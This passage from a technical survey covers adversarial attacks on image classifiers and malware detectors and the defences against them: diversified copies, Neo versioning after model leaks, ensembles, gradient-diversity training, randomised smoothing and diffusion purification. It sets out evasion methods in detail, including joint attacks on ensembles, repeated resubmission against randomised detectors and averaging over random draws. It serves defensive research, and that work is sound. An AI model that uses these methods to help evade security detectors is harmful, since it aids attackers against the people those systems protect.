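In the average score of n copies, the common part M keeps its full weight, while each secret part's weight falls to 1/n. An attacker who has one copy and must lower its score by 10 points might find it easiest to take 9 points from the secret part and 1 from M, but only the 1 point would count on another buyer's copy. With ten copies, the same change to one secret part lowers the average by only 0.9 points, so the attacker has more reason to look for weaknesses in M, which work on every copy.

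The attacker's success rate against a new copy rose roughly in line with the number of copies the attacker held. It also rose when the copies differed only in their seeds, and it stayed higher than when they differed in both seeds and attractors.

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) examined why the original attractors failed. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured how much of the drop in the correct class's score came from the original network and how much from the attractors. Most successful attacks relied almost entirely on one or the other. Attacks were more likely to exploit the original network when the image started near that network's decision boundary. With eight copies, the attractors' share of the drop became smaller.

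The new version varies the strength of the attractors. They are strong close to the original network's boundary, where attackers had been getting around them, and far from it, where strong attractors rarely change the label of an ordinary image, but weaker in between. The strength changes as the attacker alters the image, so a step-by-step search has to follow a moving target. With this change, the success rate of the earlier collusion attack levelled off at about 15%, even with many copies.

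That is a substantial improvement, but 15% may still be enough for an attacker with many files to try. The 15% figure also comes from an attack designed for the older attractors.

### Replacing a model after a leak

An attacker may break into a company's server and steal its model. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) asked how many times the company could replace a stolen model before attacks developed on the old versions worked against the new one. Collecting new training data is often impractical. One dataset they used, of 10,015 skin-lesion images, took 20 years to assemble.

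The Neo system trains each version of the model on the original data plus artificial images unrelated to the task. For example, the defender might add pictures of stop signs to the "cat" class in one version and pictures of other traffic signs in the next. The versions then classify ordinary images similarly but differ slightly on other inputs.

These differences did little to stop transfer. On average, 86.6% of attacks made on a leaked version also fooled the next one. Neo therefore adds a filter that runs each input through the new version and every leaked version. If y is the label that the new version chooses, the filter calculates

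ln(p_old ÷ p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that a leaked version and the new version give to y. It flags the input if the highest result among the leaked versions exceeds a threshold.

An attacker pushes the probability of the wrong label as high as possible on the leaked version, but can't do the same on a version they have never seen. If the leaked version gives the wrong label a probability of 99% and the new version gives it 30%, the natural logarithm of the ratio between them is about 1.2. For an ordinary image with probabilities of 95% and 90%, it is about 0.05.

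After one version leaked, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless images. An attacker with several leaked versions can look for an image that fools them all, and such an image relies less on the peculiarities of any one version. When the attacker had seven versions of the CIFAR-10 model, the filter caught 81% of attacks.

Shan and colleagues counted a leak as survived if no more than 20% of attacks then succeeded. By this standard, Neo survived an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the task and the attack. Four earlier methods for making models differ or exposing attacks, adapted for the same purpose, survived between 0.1 and 1.8.

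Shan and colleagues also tested seven attacks designed to defeat Neo. The most effective was meant to make a leaked model forget its artificial images and learn new ones, and it reduced the number of leaks Neo survived on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. Weakening an attack to get past the filter usually made it less likely to fool the new version. They still expected that someone could design a better attack.

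The standard used to evaluate Neo would be too lenient for many detectors, since an attacker could expect to succeed in about five attempts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a mail service with ten million harmless attachments a day would also wrongly flag 500,000 of them. Neo survived about four leaks when the threshold was set to avoid all false alarms. The attacks also had to produce one particular wrong class out of at least seven, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

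Neo would be difficult to use with a different copy for each customer, because its filter works only if the seller knows which versions have leaked, and a seller can't tell which buyers are attackers. Methods for tracing an attack to its source copy, like the one in *Sitatapatra*, could help if they became reliable enough.

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) also trains versions with unrelated hidden data but has the stricter goal of making each new version resist attacks as if no earlier version had existed.

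### The cost of many versions

The table gives the overhead of each copy in the experiments that reported it. The first two rows are for a small image network, and the last two for the ImageNet models.

| Method | Training per copy | Parameters or data to store per copy |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | About an hour on one processor | 78 megabytes |
| Attractors | None | 2 kilobytes |
| New key, full retraining | 60 processor-hours | 87 million parameters |
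| New key, LoRA | 20 processor-hours | 1.4 million parameters |

For a thousand customers, full retraining would take 60,000 processor-hours, or nearly seven years on one processor. The methods that need less computation leave more of the network the same in every copy. This was a serious weakness for LoRA, and it could be one for attractors if an attacker can read the parameters. Training models together to make them differ takes even more computation than full retraining, because the amount grows with the square of the number of models. Zhang and colleagues cite two such experiments, one that produced two models and one that produced six.

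Neo also gets slower over time, because each leak adds another model to run. After seven leaks, classifying an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. The old models have to stay on the server, so the next attacker to breach it can steal all of them.

Using different copies also slows repairs. Cylance could send everyone the same fix within three days, but a seller with a thousand separately trained copies would have to retrain and recheck each one.

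## Ensembles of separately trained detectors

A defender can run several detectors on every input and combine their outputs, instead of giving each customer a different copy. The attacker then has to evade enough of the detectors to change the combined decision. How hard that is depends on the combination rule and on whether they share weaknesses.

### The effect of the combination rule

The numbers in this subsection are invented. Suppose five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent. If the ensemble flags an input whenever any member does, a harmless input passes only when all five pass it:

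false alarms = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

To bring the ensemble's false-alarm rate back to 1%, the defender has to lower each member's rate to about 0.2%, which makes each member miss more unwanted inputs. If the members tend to make the same mistakes, the ensemble's false-alarm rate is below 4.9%, though never below 1%.

Now suppose an attacker makes inputs that evade one of the five, and that the transfer rate to each of the others is 35%. If the other four detectors fail independently, the share of these inputs that evades all four is

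0.35⁴ ≈ 1.5%.

But perhaps 20% of the attacker's inputs exploit a weakness that all five detectors share. Those inputs always evade the other four. Let q be the transfer rate for the remaining 80%, which evade each detector independently. For the overall transfer rate to be 35%,

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × q = 0.35, so q = 0.1875.

The share that evades all four is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1875⁴ ≈ 20.1%.

The transfer rate between any two detectors is the same in both cases, but the shared weakness lets through 13 times as many inputs. Adding more detectors would bring the 1.5% close to zero and leave the other figure at 20%. The same numbers give these results for other rules:

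| Rule | False alarms | Evasion, independent failures | Evasion, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any member flags | 4.9% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Majority vote | 0.001% | 44% | 33% |
| Pick one member at random | 1% | 48% | 48% |

A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms, so the defender could lower the members' thresholds to catch more. The shared weakness harms the vote less because it concentrates the same number of transfers in fewer inputs. We can't use the rates above to predict what happens if the ensemble averages its members' scores, because one very confident member can then outweigh several that are slightly wrong.

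Knight and Leveson's programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, so a defender should measure how often inputs evade the whole ensemble. That measurement covers only an attacker who crafts inputs against one member and relies on them to evade the others too. An attacker who can inspect every member can search for an input that evades them all.

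### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, carried out such a search against three combined defences. Their attacker knew everything about each defence and looked for the smallest change to an image that would get past it. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. For each dataset, they started with 100 random test images and dropped those the classifier already got wrong.

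One of the defences, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers expected the two copies to complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. They reported 99.74% accuracy in telling ordinary images from attacked ones, but used attacks that were not designed to evade the defence.

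He and colleagues tried to alter images so that all three versions would give the same wrong answer, and they succeeded with every image. The table gives the average size of the change.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, evading the combination took a change 23% larger than evading fewer colours alone. On CIFAR-10, it seems to have taken a smaller one. This is odd, because an image that passes the combined test should nearly always fool the classifier with fewer colours too. The search against fewer colours alone probably missed some smaller changes, so these figures are only upper bounds on the change needed.

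Another defence used 21 networks to read handwritten digits. One network knew all ten digits, and each of the other 20 specialised in a subset, chosen according to which digits networks tend to confuse under attack. The designers expected that no attack could fool all the relevant networks at once. Warren He and colleagues attacked the ensemble by minimising the sum of the networks' errors, and for every image they found a change that made all the relevant networks agree on the same wrong digit. The average size of the change was 2.50, which was 81% more than for a single network. Part of the increase may come from a harder task, since the attack on the ensemble had to produce a randomly chosen digit and the attack on the single network apparently did not.

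For their last test, they combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. All three look for signs that someone has tampered with an image before it reaches a CIFAR-10 classifier. Gong's detector is a network trained on ordinary and attacked images. Metzen's is similar but reads the classifier's inner layers. Feinman's checks whether the values in the classifier's last hidden layer are typical of ordinary images. The ensemble flags an image if any of the three does.

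Let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the detectors' scores, with a positive score meaning that the detector flags the image. Then

D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x))

is positive whenever the ensemble flags it. The attacker adds an imaginary eleventh class, "tampered", to the classifier's ten and gives it the score

(D(x) + 1) × (highest score among the ten classes).

If D(x) is positive, "tampered" gets the highest score. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary attack on this eleven-class classifier and aim for any wrong class except "tampered". The resulting input fools the original classifier and evades all three detectors. The average change rose from 0.11 without the detectors to 0.18 with them, which was still too small to see.

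He and colleagues suspected that transfer between the detectors had made this easier. To check, they made images that evaded each detector and tried them on the other two.

| Images made to evade | Evade Gong's | Evade Metzen's | Evade Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added little to the ensemble, since it missed more than 90% of the images made to evade either Gong's or Metzen's detector. But transfer only partly explains why the ensemble failed. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half the images made to evade the other, yet the joint attack still found small changes that evaded both. Transfer rates don't measure how well a joint attack works, because they are based on images made to evade only one detector.

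### Changing only the seed

The detectors in that ensemble differed in design. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds is easier to build, but its members have more in common. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of several image networks from different seeds. They attacked each copy with projected gradient descent, changing pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tested the resulting images on the other nine. They counted only test images that both the attacked copy and the copy being tested had classified correctly before the attack.

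The table gives averages over the 90 ordered pairs for CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. SGD and Adam are two common optimisers, which are procedures for adjusting a network's parameters during training.

| Network | Optimiser | Images that fooled the first copy | Also fooled the second | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | 9,085 | 8,166 | 90% |
| ResNet18 | Adam | 9,080 | 8,915 | 98% |
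| VGG11 | SGD | 7,039 | 4,123 | 59% |
| VGG11 | Adam | 3,288 | 1,681 | 52% |
| VGG11 with normalisation | SGD | 8,623 | 7,161 | 83% |
| VGG11 with normalisation | Adam | 8,287 | 4,068 | 49% |

Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that the seed makes no significant difference, because the results hardly varied between pairs of seeds. But that small variation shows only that no pair was much better than the rest. The stronger evidence is that a new seed stopped about half the attacks at best and 2% at worst.

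The choice of attack mattered far more than the choice of seed. With the Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence set to 0, so that it stopped as soon as the first ResNet18 made a mistake, only 349 of 9,085 images (3.9%) transferred. With confidence set to 30, 7,470 of 9,009 (82.9%) transferred, and the average change to an image grew from 0.18 to 0.99. Taran and colleagues had tested their secret keys only with confidence set to 0.

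The report also suggests mixing optimisers to make an ensemble more varied. Its evidence is that images made on networks trained with SGD often fooled networks trained with Adam, but not the reverse. For ResNet18 under the high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack, the rates were 88% from SGD to Adam and 15% from Adam to SGD. But that attack made much smaller changes to images on the Adam networks, 0.27 on average compared with 0.99, which may account for most of the difference. With projected gradient descent, which allowed the same change on both, the rates were 92% and 95%. Compared with using SGD for both copies, mixing optimisers reduced transfer for the normalised VGG11 but raised it for the plain one.

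### Different architectures

Networks with different architectures can differ more than networks that share one. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly and altered them with each of three attacks on one network. They reported the highest share of images that any one attack got the other network to misclassify.

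The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for a large transformer (ViT-L-16), a large convolutional network (BiT-101x3) and a smaller one (ResNet-164). Where both networks have the same architecture, the second is an independently trained copy.

| Images made on | Fool ViT-L-16 | Fool BiT-101x3 | Fool ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
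| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

For all eight networks in the study, attacks transferred between independent copies 86% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture often brought the rate below 20%, but images made to fool the transformer still fooled the large convolutional network almost half the time.

The ResNet's low rates may also be partly due to its training, because both large networks had learned from the same collection of images before training on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet had not. A deeper version of the same design usually isn't different enough to keep most images from transferring. On ImageNet, 87% of the images made on a ResNet with 50 layers fooled one with 152, and 89% transferred the other way. Two sizes of the BiT network were an exception, with rates of only 25% and 28%.

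### Attacking dissimilar networks together

Mahmood and colleagues then built an ensemble of a transformer and a BiT network that classifies each image with one of the two, chosen at random. On ImageNet, an attack on the transformer alone always fooled it and fooled the BiT network 26.3% of the time. That attack would fool the ensemble (100% + 26.3%) ÷ 2 ≈ 63% of the time, so the defender might expect to classify the other 37% of attacked images correctly.

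Their joint attack left far fewer. At each step, it computes how to change the image to increase each network's error, then takes a weighted sum of these changes. In the transformer's change, it also emphasises the parts of the image that the transformer attends to most. The attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 91.8% on ImageNet.

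Because the system chooses between two networks with equal probability, a success rate of 91.8% means that at least 83.6% of the images fooled both. The highest transfer rate between those two networks was 26.3%, so an attack on either network alone would have missed most of the images that could fool both.

With equal weights, the CIFAR-10 ensemble still classified 47.5% of attacked images correctly. The best weights found, 0.998 for the transformer and 0.0002 for the BiT network, reduced this to 26%. A defender who tested only equal weights would have thought the ensemble almost twice as robust.

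Ravikumar and colleagues traced a similar problem to averaging across networks. Suppose that brightening a pixel slightly raises one network's error by 10 and lowers the errors of two others by 1 each. An attack that averages these effects brightens the pixel, although this helps against only one network and an attacker facing a majority vote needs to fool two. Their attack ignores the size of each effect and makes the change that raises the error of most networks, so it darkens the pixel. It was up to 1.56 times as successful as averaging.

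They used this attack to test ensembles whose members they had chosen for low transfer between pairs. The best combinations included networks whose inputs have only two or four levels of each colour. At a change of about 2.5 out of 255, a vote among an ordinary ResNet18, a two-level one and a four-level one classified 8.43 times as many attacked images correctly as the ordinary network alone, but only 1.30 times as many as the two-level network alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from including a more robust member. The two-level network classified only 78% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93% for the ordinary one, and the vote made up for much of this loss.

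The ensemble of a transformer and a BiT network held up better against attackers who couldn't inspect it. Against an attacker who saw only the labels and made up to 10,000 queries per image, the ensemble's accuracy was higher than a single network's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from the random choice of network, which gives inconsistent answers to an attacker who adjusts an image step by step. In another test, the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled them with the ensemble's answers, and trained a substitute model on them. The ensemble correctly classified 57% of the images crafted to fool the substitute, about 26 points more than a single network.

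### Rewarding different mistakes

Independent training leaves the differences between members to chance. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, instead trained the members together using adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which rewards them for disagreeing about wrong answers. It does not reward disagreement about the right answer, because that would make the ensemble less accurate. Given a picture of a dog, every network should assign a high probability to "dog", but one might divide the remaining probability among cars, frogs and ships, and another among planes, trucks and cats. A change that pushes one network towards "frog" is then less likely to push the other the same way.

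To measure the disagreement, ADP takes each network's probabilities for the wrong classes and rescales them into a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity is

det(MᵀM).

For two networks this equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If one network gives three wrong classes probabilities of 6%, 2% and 0%, and the other gives them 2%, 6% and 0%, then c = 0.6 and the diversity is 0.64. Diversity ranges from 0, when both networks split probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, to 1, when no wrong class receives probability from both.

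Training minimises

(sum of the networks' errors) − α × H − β × log(diversity),

where α and β are weights and H measures how evenly the ensemble's average prediction is spread over the classes. Without H, the networks would learn to give the right answer a probability of 100%, which leaves nothing to disagree about.

Pang and colleagues tested three small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of projected gradient descent. ADP roughly doubled accuracy under the weaker attack and reduced the error rate on unaltered images from 6.8% to 6.6%. *TRS* (2021), which introduced a competing method, later tested ADP with 50 steps. The table gives accuracy under attack, with the size of the change to the image on a scale of 0 to 1.

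| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary ensemble, 10 steps | ADP, 10 steps | ADP, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.02 | 6.6% | 30.4% | 0.1% |

On MNIST, ADP's accuracy at a change of 0.1 fell from 82.8% to 4.5%. A rival team produced the later results, so differences in training may explain some of the drop. Still, an attacker can easily take 50 steps instead of ten, and a defence that depends on the attacker stopping early offers little security.

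ADP also can't train an ordinary detector, which has only two classes, harmless and malicious. Each input then has only one wrong class, and rescaling sets that class's probability to 1 in every network. The diversity is therefore always zero, and its logarithm is undefined.

### Why unrelated gradients are not enough

A method that works with two classes can compare the members' gradients instead. The gradient of a detector's score is the direction in which small changes to an input raise the score fastest, so an attacker changes the input in the opposite direction to lower the score. If two detectors have perpendicular gradients, the best small change for evading one has almost no effect on the other.

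Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained pairs of small MNIST networks to have perpendicular gradients. Transfer between the networks fell from 27% to 12% one way and from 31% to 13% the other way. But they showed that an attacker can still lower both scores at once by moving in a direction between the two gradients.

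Suppose the attacker must lower each of two detectors' scores by 3 points, and moving one unit along a detector's gradient lowers its score by 1 point. Evading one detector takes a change of 3. If the gradients are perpendicular, evading both takes 3 units along each, for a total change of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, which is 1.41 times as much. Adam and colleagues say the change has to double, but their figure is the multiplier on the average of the two gradients, which is shorter than either gradient.

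For other angles, let c be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A change of size d in the direction midway between them lowers each score by d × √((1 + c)/2), so the attacker needs

√(2/(1 + c))

times the change that evades one detector. With n perpendicular gradients, the factor is √n. Five detectors would therefore require only 2.2 times the change, and a malware author who can add any amount of unused text to a file may not even notice the difference.

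Gradients that point in exactly opposite directions would do better, at least for small changes, because anything that lowers one score raises the other. Adam and colleagues tried to train such pairs and reached an average cosine of about −0.9. But transfer rose to 44% and 49%, higher than with no special training. They suggest that the gradients may not have been opposite enough, or that the attack moved past the region where the gradients were opposite.

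Comparing gradients has another weakness, because a gradient describes a detector only near the current input and can change direction after a small step. In the TRS study, an ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after an attack that took a single step of 0.02. After 50 smaller steps with a total change of at most 0.01, it classified none correctly.

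### Smoother detectors

The method that *TRS* proposes therefore also makes the networks smoother, so that their gradients change slowly from place to place. For each pair of networks F and G, it adds a penalty to the training objective:

λ₁ × |cosine between the gradients of their errors| + λ₂ × (largest total gradient size near the image).

The first part pushes the gradients towards perpendicular. The absolute value keeps training from making them opposite, which would make the two networks respond in opposite ways to the same change. For the second part, training searches near each image for the point where the gradients are largest and reduces them there. With smaller gradients, the attacker gains less from each step, and the network tends to be smoother.

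The paper supports this with an upper limit on transfer for attacks that aim for a particular wrong class and make small enough changes:

P(transfer) ≤ (e_F + e_G) ÷ (m − εB × (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here e_F and e_G are the networks' average errors on ordinary images, and m is the smallest error of either network measured against the attacker's chosen class. ε is the size of the change the attacker can make. B is the largest gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two networks' gradients. β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change, so a lower β means a smoother network.

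The figures below are invented, with e_F + e_G = 0.2, m = 4 and εB = 1.

| Gradients | Smooth networks, βε² = 0.2 | Rough networks, βε² = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical directions, S = 1 | 11% | 40% |
| Perpendicular, S = 0 | 10% | 25% |

In this example, smoothing the networks lowers the limit much more than making their gradients perpendicular does. Smaller and steadier gradients also make each network harder to fool on its own, so much of the protection may come from this rather than from differences between the networks.

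The tests are consistent with a benefit from smoothness. Under the 50-step attack on CIFAR-10, the full method classified 50.5% of images correctly at a change of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02, compared with 0% at both for the ensemble trained only on gradient similarity. DVERGE, another diversity method, trains members to rely on different brittle features and reached 37.1% and 10.5%.

The TRS ensemble also did well on MNIST, keeping 85.1% accuracy under a 50-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.15. But an attack that limits the overall change rather than the change to each pixel reduced its accuracy to 1.4%. The team that designed TRS ran all of these tests. For comparison, Pang and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 ensemble with ordinary adversarial training had 32.8% accuracy under their ten-step attack at a change of 0.02, and that adding ADP raised this only to 36.2%.

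## Detectors that draw new randomness for each decision

Some detectors use fresh randomness for every decision instead of keeping one seed or key, so they may flag a file today and pass the same file tomorrow.

### Where the randomness enters

*Faults That Fortify* (2026) sorts randomised defences by whether they randomise the input, the features inside the network, or the network's parameters. A system can also pick one member of an ensemble at random, as Mahmood and colleagues did with a pair of image networks.

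*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) compares three defences that randomise the input image. Cropping-rescaling averages a classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. Region-based classification takes a majority vote over 10,000 random points close to the image. Randomised squeezing, the paper's own design, adds a small random amount to every colour value, then smooths the image or reduces its colours, and classifies the result once. On ImageNet, the best compromise was to change each value by up to a tenth of its range. Too much noise made the classifier useless on ordinary images.

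Randomised squeezing made the classifier more accurate against attackers who knew the original network but not the defence. Attackers who knew everything defeated all three defences, although they needed more steps or larger changes when there was more randomness.

*Faults That Fortify* gets its randomness from hardware by lowering a graphics processor's voltage during training, which introduces random errors into the calculations. The finished network runs without these errors and always gives the same answer to the same input, so the errors act like a seed rather than fresh randomness for each decision.

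### Trying the same file again

Suppose an altered file evades one of an ensemble's five members, and the ensemble picks a member at random for each decision. The file passes one try in five on average, and the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the ensemble flagged a file whenever any member did, the other four members would catch this file every time, so resubmitting it would not help the attacker. But the defender would also get more false alarms.

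Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see only whether the file passed. If the detector flags the file with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it flags all N tries with probability

p^N.

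A detector can instead make its random choices once and keep them for every decision. On average, it flags the same share of files on the first try as a detector that draws new choices each time, but it gives each file the same answer on every later try. If a detector that draws new choices has a 90% chance of flagging each of 100 altered files on any try, only about 35 of them will be flagged on all of their first ten tries (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With fixed choices, about 90 will be flagged every time, however often the attacker resubmits them.

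The difference comes entirely from files that the detector flags on some draws and passes on others. Sharad and colleagues' noise produced this variation for many attacked MNIST digits, each of which would otherwise have fooled the classifier either always or never. Their evaluation allowed only one attempt per original image, so it didn't measure how much an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly.

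Fixed choices can be worse for the defender, because an attacker who finds a file that passes can keep using it. If they send it to a million people protected by the same detector, it reaches all of them. If the detector makes new random choices for each delivery, a file that passes 10% of the time reaches about 100,000. New random choices therefore limit attacks that depend on volume, but they help an attacker who needs only one success, such as someone trying to break into a company.

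A defender could try to make repeated submissions of the same file useless by computing the random choices from a secret key and the file's contents, so that the same file always gets the same answer. But the attacker could change one unused byte in the file to get a new draw.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing reduces the repetition problem by taking many draws for each decision. It adds different random noise to each of many copies of an input, classifies them all and takes the majority answer.

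Suppose the underlying detector flags 60% of the noisy copies of a malicious image, and the system flags the image if the detector flags more than half of its copies. The table gives the attacker's chance of evading the system at least once.

| Noisy copies per decision | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 15% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 24% | 94% |
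| 1,000 | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

With enough copies, the vote almost always gives the same answer, so the attacker gains nothing by trying again. But the detector has to run a thousand times for each decision, and even more for images where it flags close to half of the copies.

Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated tries affect accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with no adversarial changes. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. They compared this with a version that reused the same noise patterns for every decision. Repeated tries made the randomised version less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size they tested, including the 100 copies the method's designers used.

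### A guarantee from noise

Randomised smoothing can also guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter its answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, defines the smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the label y for which P[f(x + η) = y] is highest,

where f is the original classifier and η is random noise from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability takes every possible noise pattern into account, so g itself is not random. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which adapts smoothing to attacks on training data, accordingly describes the smoothed classifier as deterministic. The randomness arises only because a real system has to estimate g from a limited number of copies.

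A small change to an image also moves its noisy copies only slightly. The possible copies before and after the change mostly overlap, so the share that the detector flags can't change much. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives the general form of the guarantee, in which the answer stays constant within a radius that depends on the probabilities of the two most likely labels. For a detector with only two labels, the radius is

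R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability of the more likely label and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a label with a probability of 99% gives a radius of about 1.16, and one with a probability of 60% gives only 0.13. The radius limits the overall change to the input, not the change to each value.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector except the noise it will draw. This is a strong argument for using noise, but the protection comes from averaging rather than from the noise being unpredictable. The guarantee also covers only changes within the radius, so it is little help against a malware author who can add thousands of bytes to a file.

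The guarantee no longer applies if the system reuses noise patterns that the attacker knows, because the attacker can design a change for those patterns. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, however, knowing the patterns did not help attackers once the system used about five copies per decision.

### Attacking the average

An attacker can often find a change that works for many possible draws without predicting the next one. The standard method, expectation over transformation, is the one that attackers of keyed image classifiers adapted to average over guessed keys. Here the attacker averages over k random draws of their own at each step. If s(x; r) is the score of input x under draw r, the attacker tries to minimise

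(1/k) × [s(x; r₁) + … + s(x; r_k)].

A huge number of possible draws need not make it harder for an attacker to estimate the average effect of a change, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the detector's score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between draws. With 25 draws, the standard error of the attacker's estimate is 2 ÷ √25 = 0.4 points, so the attacker will usually see that brightening the pixel helps, whether there are a thousand possible draws or 2^256.

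Disagreement between the draws makes the attack much harder. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the attacker would need 2,500 draws for the same precision. And if every change that works under some draws fails under most others, even an attacker who knows the exact average won't find a change that works reliably.

### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that can generate images by gradually removing noise. A separate classifier labels the result. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's change so that the diffusion model removes both.

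Lucas and colleagues tested how much of DiffPure's robustness depends on new noise. The original classified 88% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A version that always added the same noise pattern got 67% right, one that alternated between two patterns got 83%, and one that cycled through three matched the original. They concluded that most of the robustness came from removing the noise, not from its unpredictability. They found even smaller differences for randomised smoothing with several copies and for another defence that adds noise and then refines the image.

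Liu and Wei (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about diffusion models in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Noise used by the system | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New each time | None | 86.0% |
| New each time | Without averaging | 71.9% |
| New each time | Averaged over draws | 59.3% |
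| Fixed | Made with the same noise | 23.7% |
| Fixed | Made with different noise | 77.4% |

The two studies may disagree because they fixed different sources of randomness. Many diffusion models use random numbers when removing noise as well as when adding it. Liu and Wei fixed both, while Lucas and colleagues describe fixing only the noise added at the start. The attack Lucas and colleagues used may also have been too weak. It came from the AutoAttack collection, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) questions whether AutoAttack is reliable against these defences. Using exact gradients and averaging over draws, that study found DiffPure less robust than its designers had claimed. Liu and Wei cite two later evaluations that put DiffPure's accuracy under attack at about 46%, compared with the 71% its designers reported.

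Liu and Wei describe expectation over transformation as a transfer attack, because the attacker's random draws differ from the one the system will use. In their tests, the best changes for two different noise patterns had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08. Averaging over draws produced a change with a similarity of 0.17 to the best change for a given pattern. In their simplified geometric model, such a change has to be about six times as large as the best one to succeed. The defence may therefore offer much less protection if the attacker can make larger changes.

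Lucas and colleagues studied white-box attackers, who know any fixed noise that the system uses, so their advice to avoid randomness doesn't settle whether a secret key is useful. They suggest studying how much an attacker's knowledge of a fixed seed matters. In the last two rows of the table, the system with fixed noise classified 23.7% of attacked images correctly when the attacker knew the noise and 77.4% when the attacker had used different noise. An attacker who averaged over many guesses would probably reduce the second figure to around 59%, as with new noise, because a fixed draw that the attacker doesn't know is as hard to predict as a new one. Resubmitting the same image wouldn't help against fixed noise, but the attacker could use the system's answers to adapt the image to that noise.

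Other kinds of change can defeat these defences even with new noise. *TARO* (2026) tested two diffusion defences against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth changes across large areas of an image. These changes are hard for diffusion models to remove because they resemble parts of natural pictures. The attack averaged over 20 draws and reduced both defences to 0% accuracy. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result isn't directly comparable with Liu and Wei's. *TARO* also presents a new diffusion defence that held up much better in the paper's own tests.

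The number of draws also matters when judging new defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a new randomised network correctly classified 76.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 86.8% of unattacked ones. The paper warns that randomised defences are easy to overestimate and tests several kinds of attack, but the attack that produced the 76.1% figure averaged only five draws per step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used 20. If the new network's draws differ as much as Liu and Wei's did, an attack that averages more draws could reduce its accuracy to below 76.1%.

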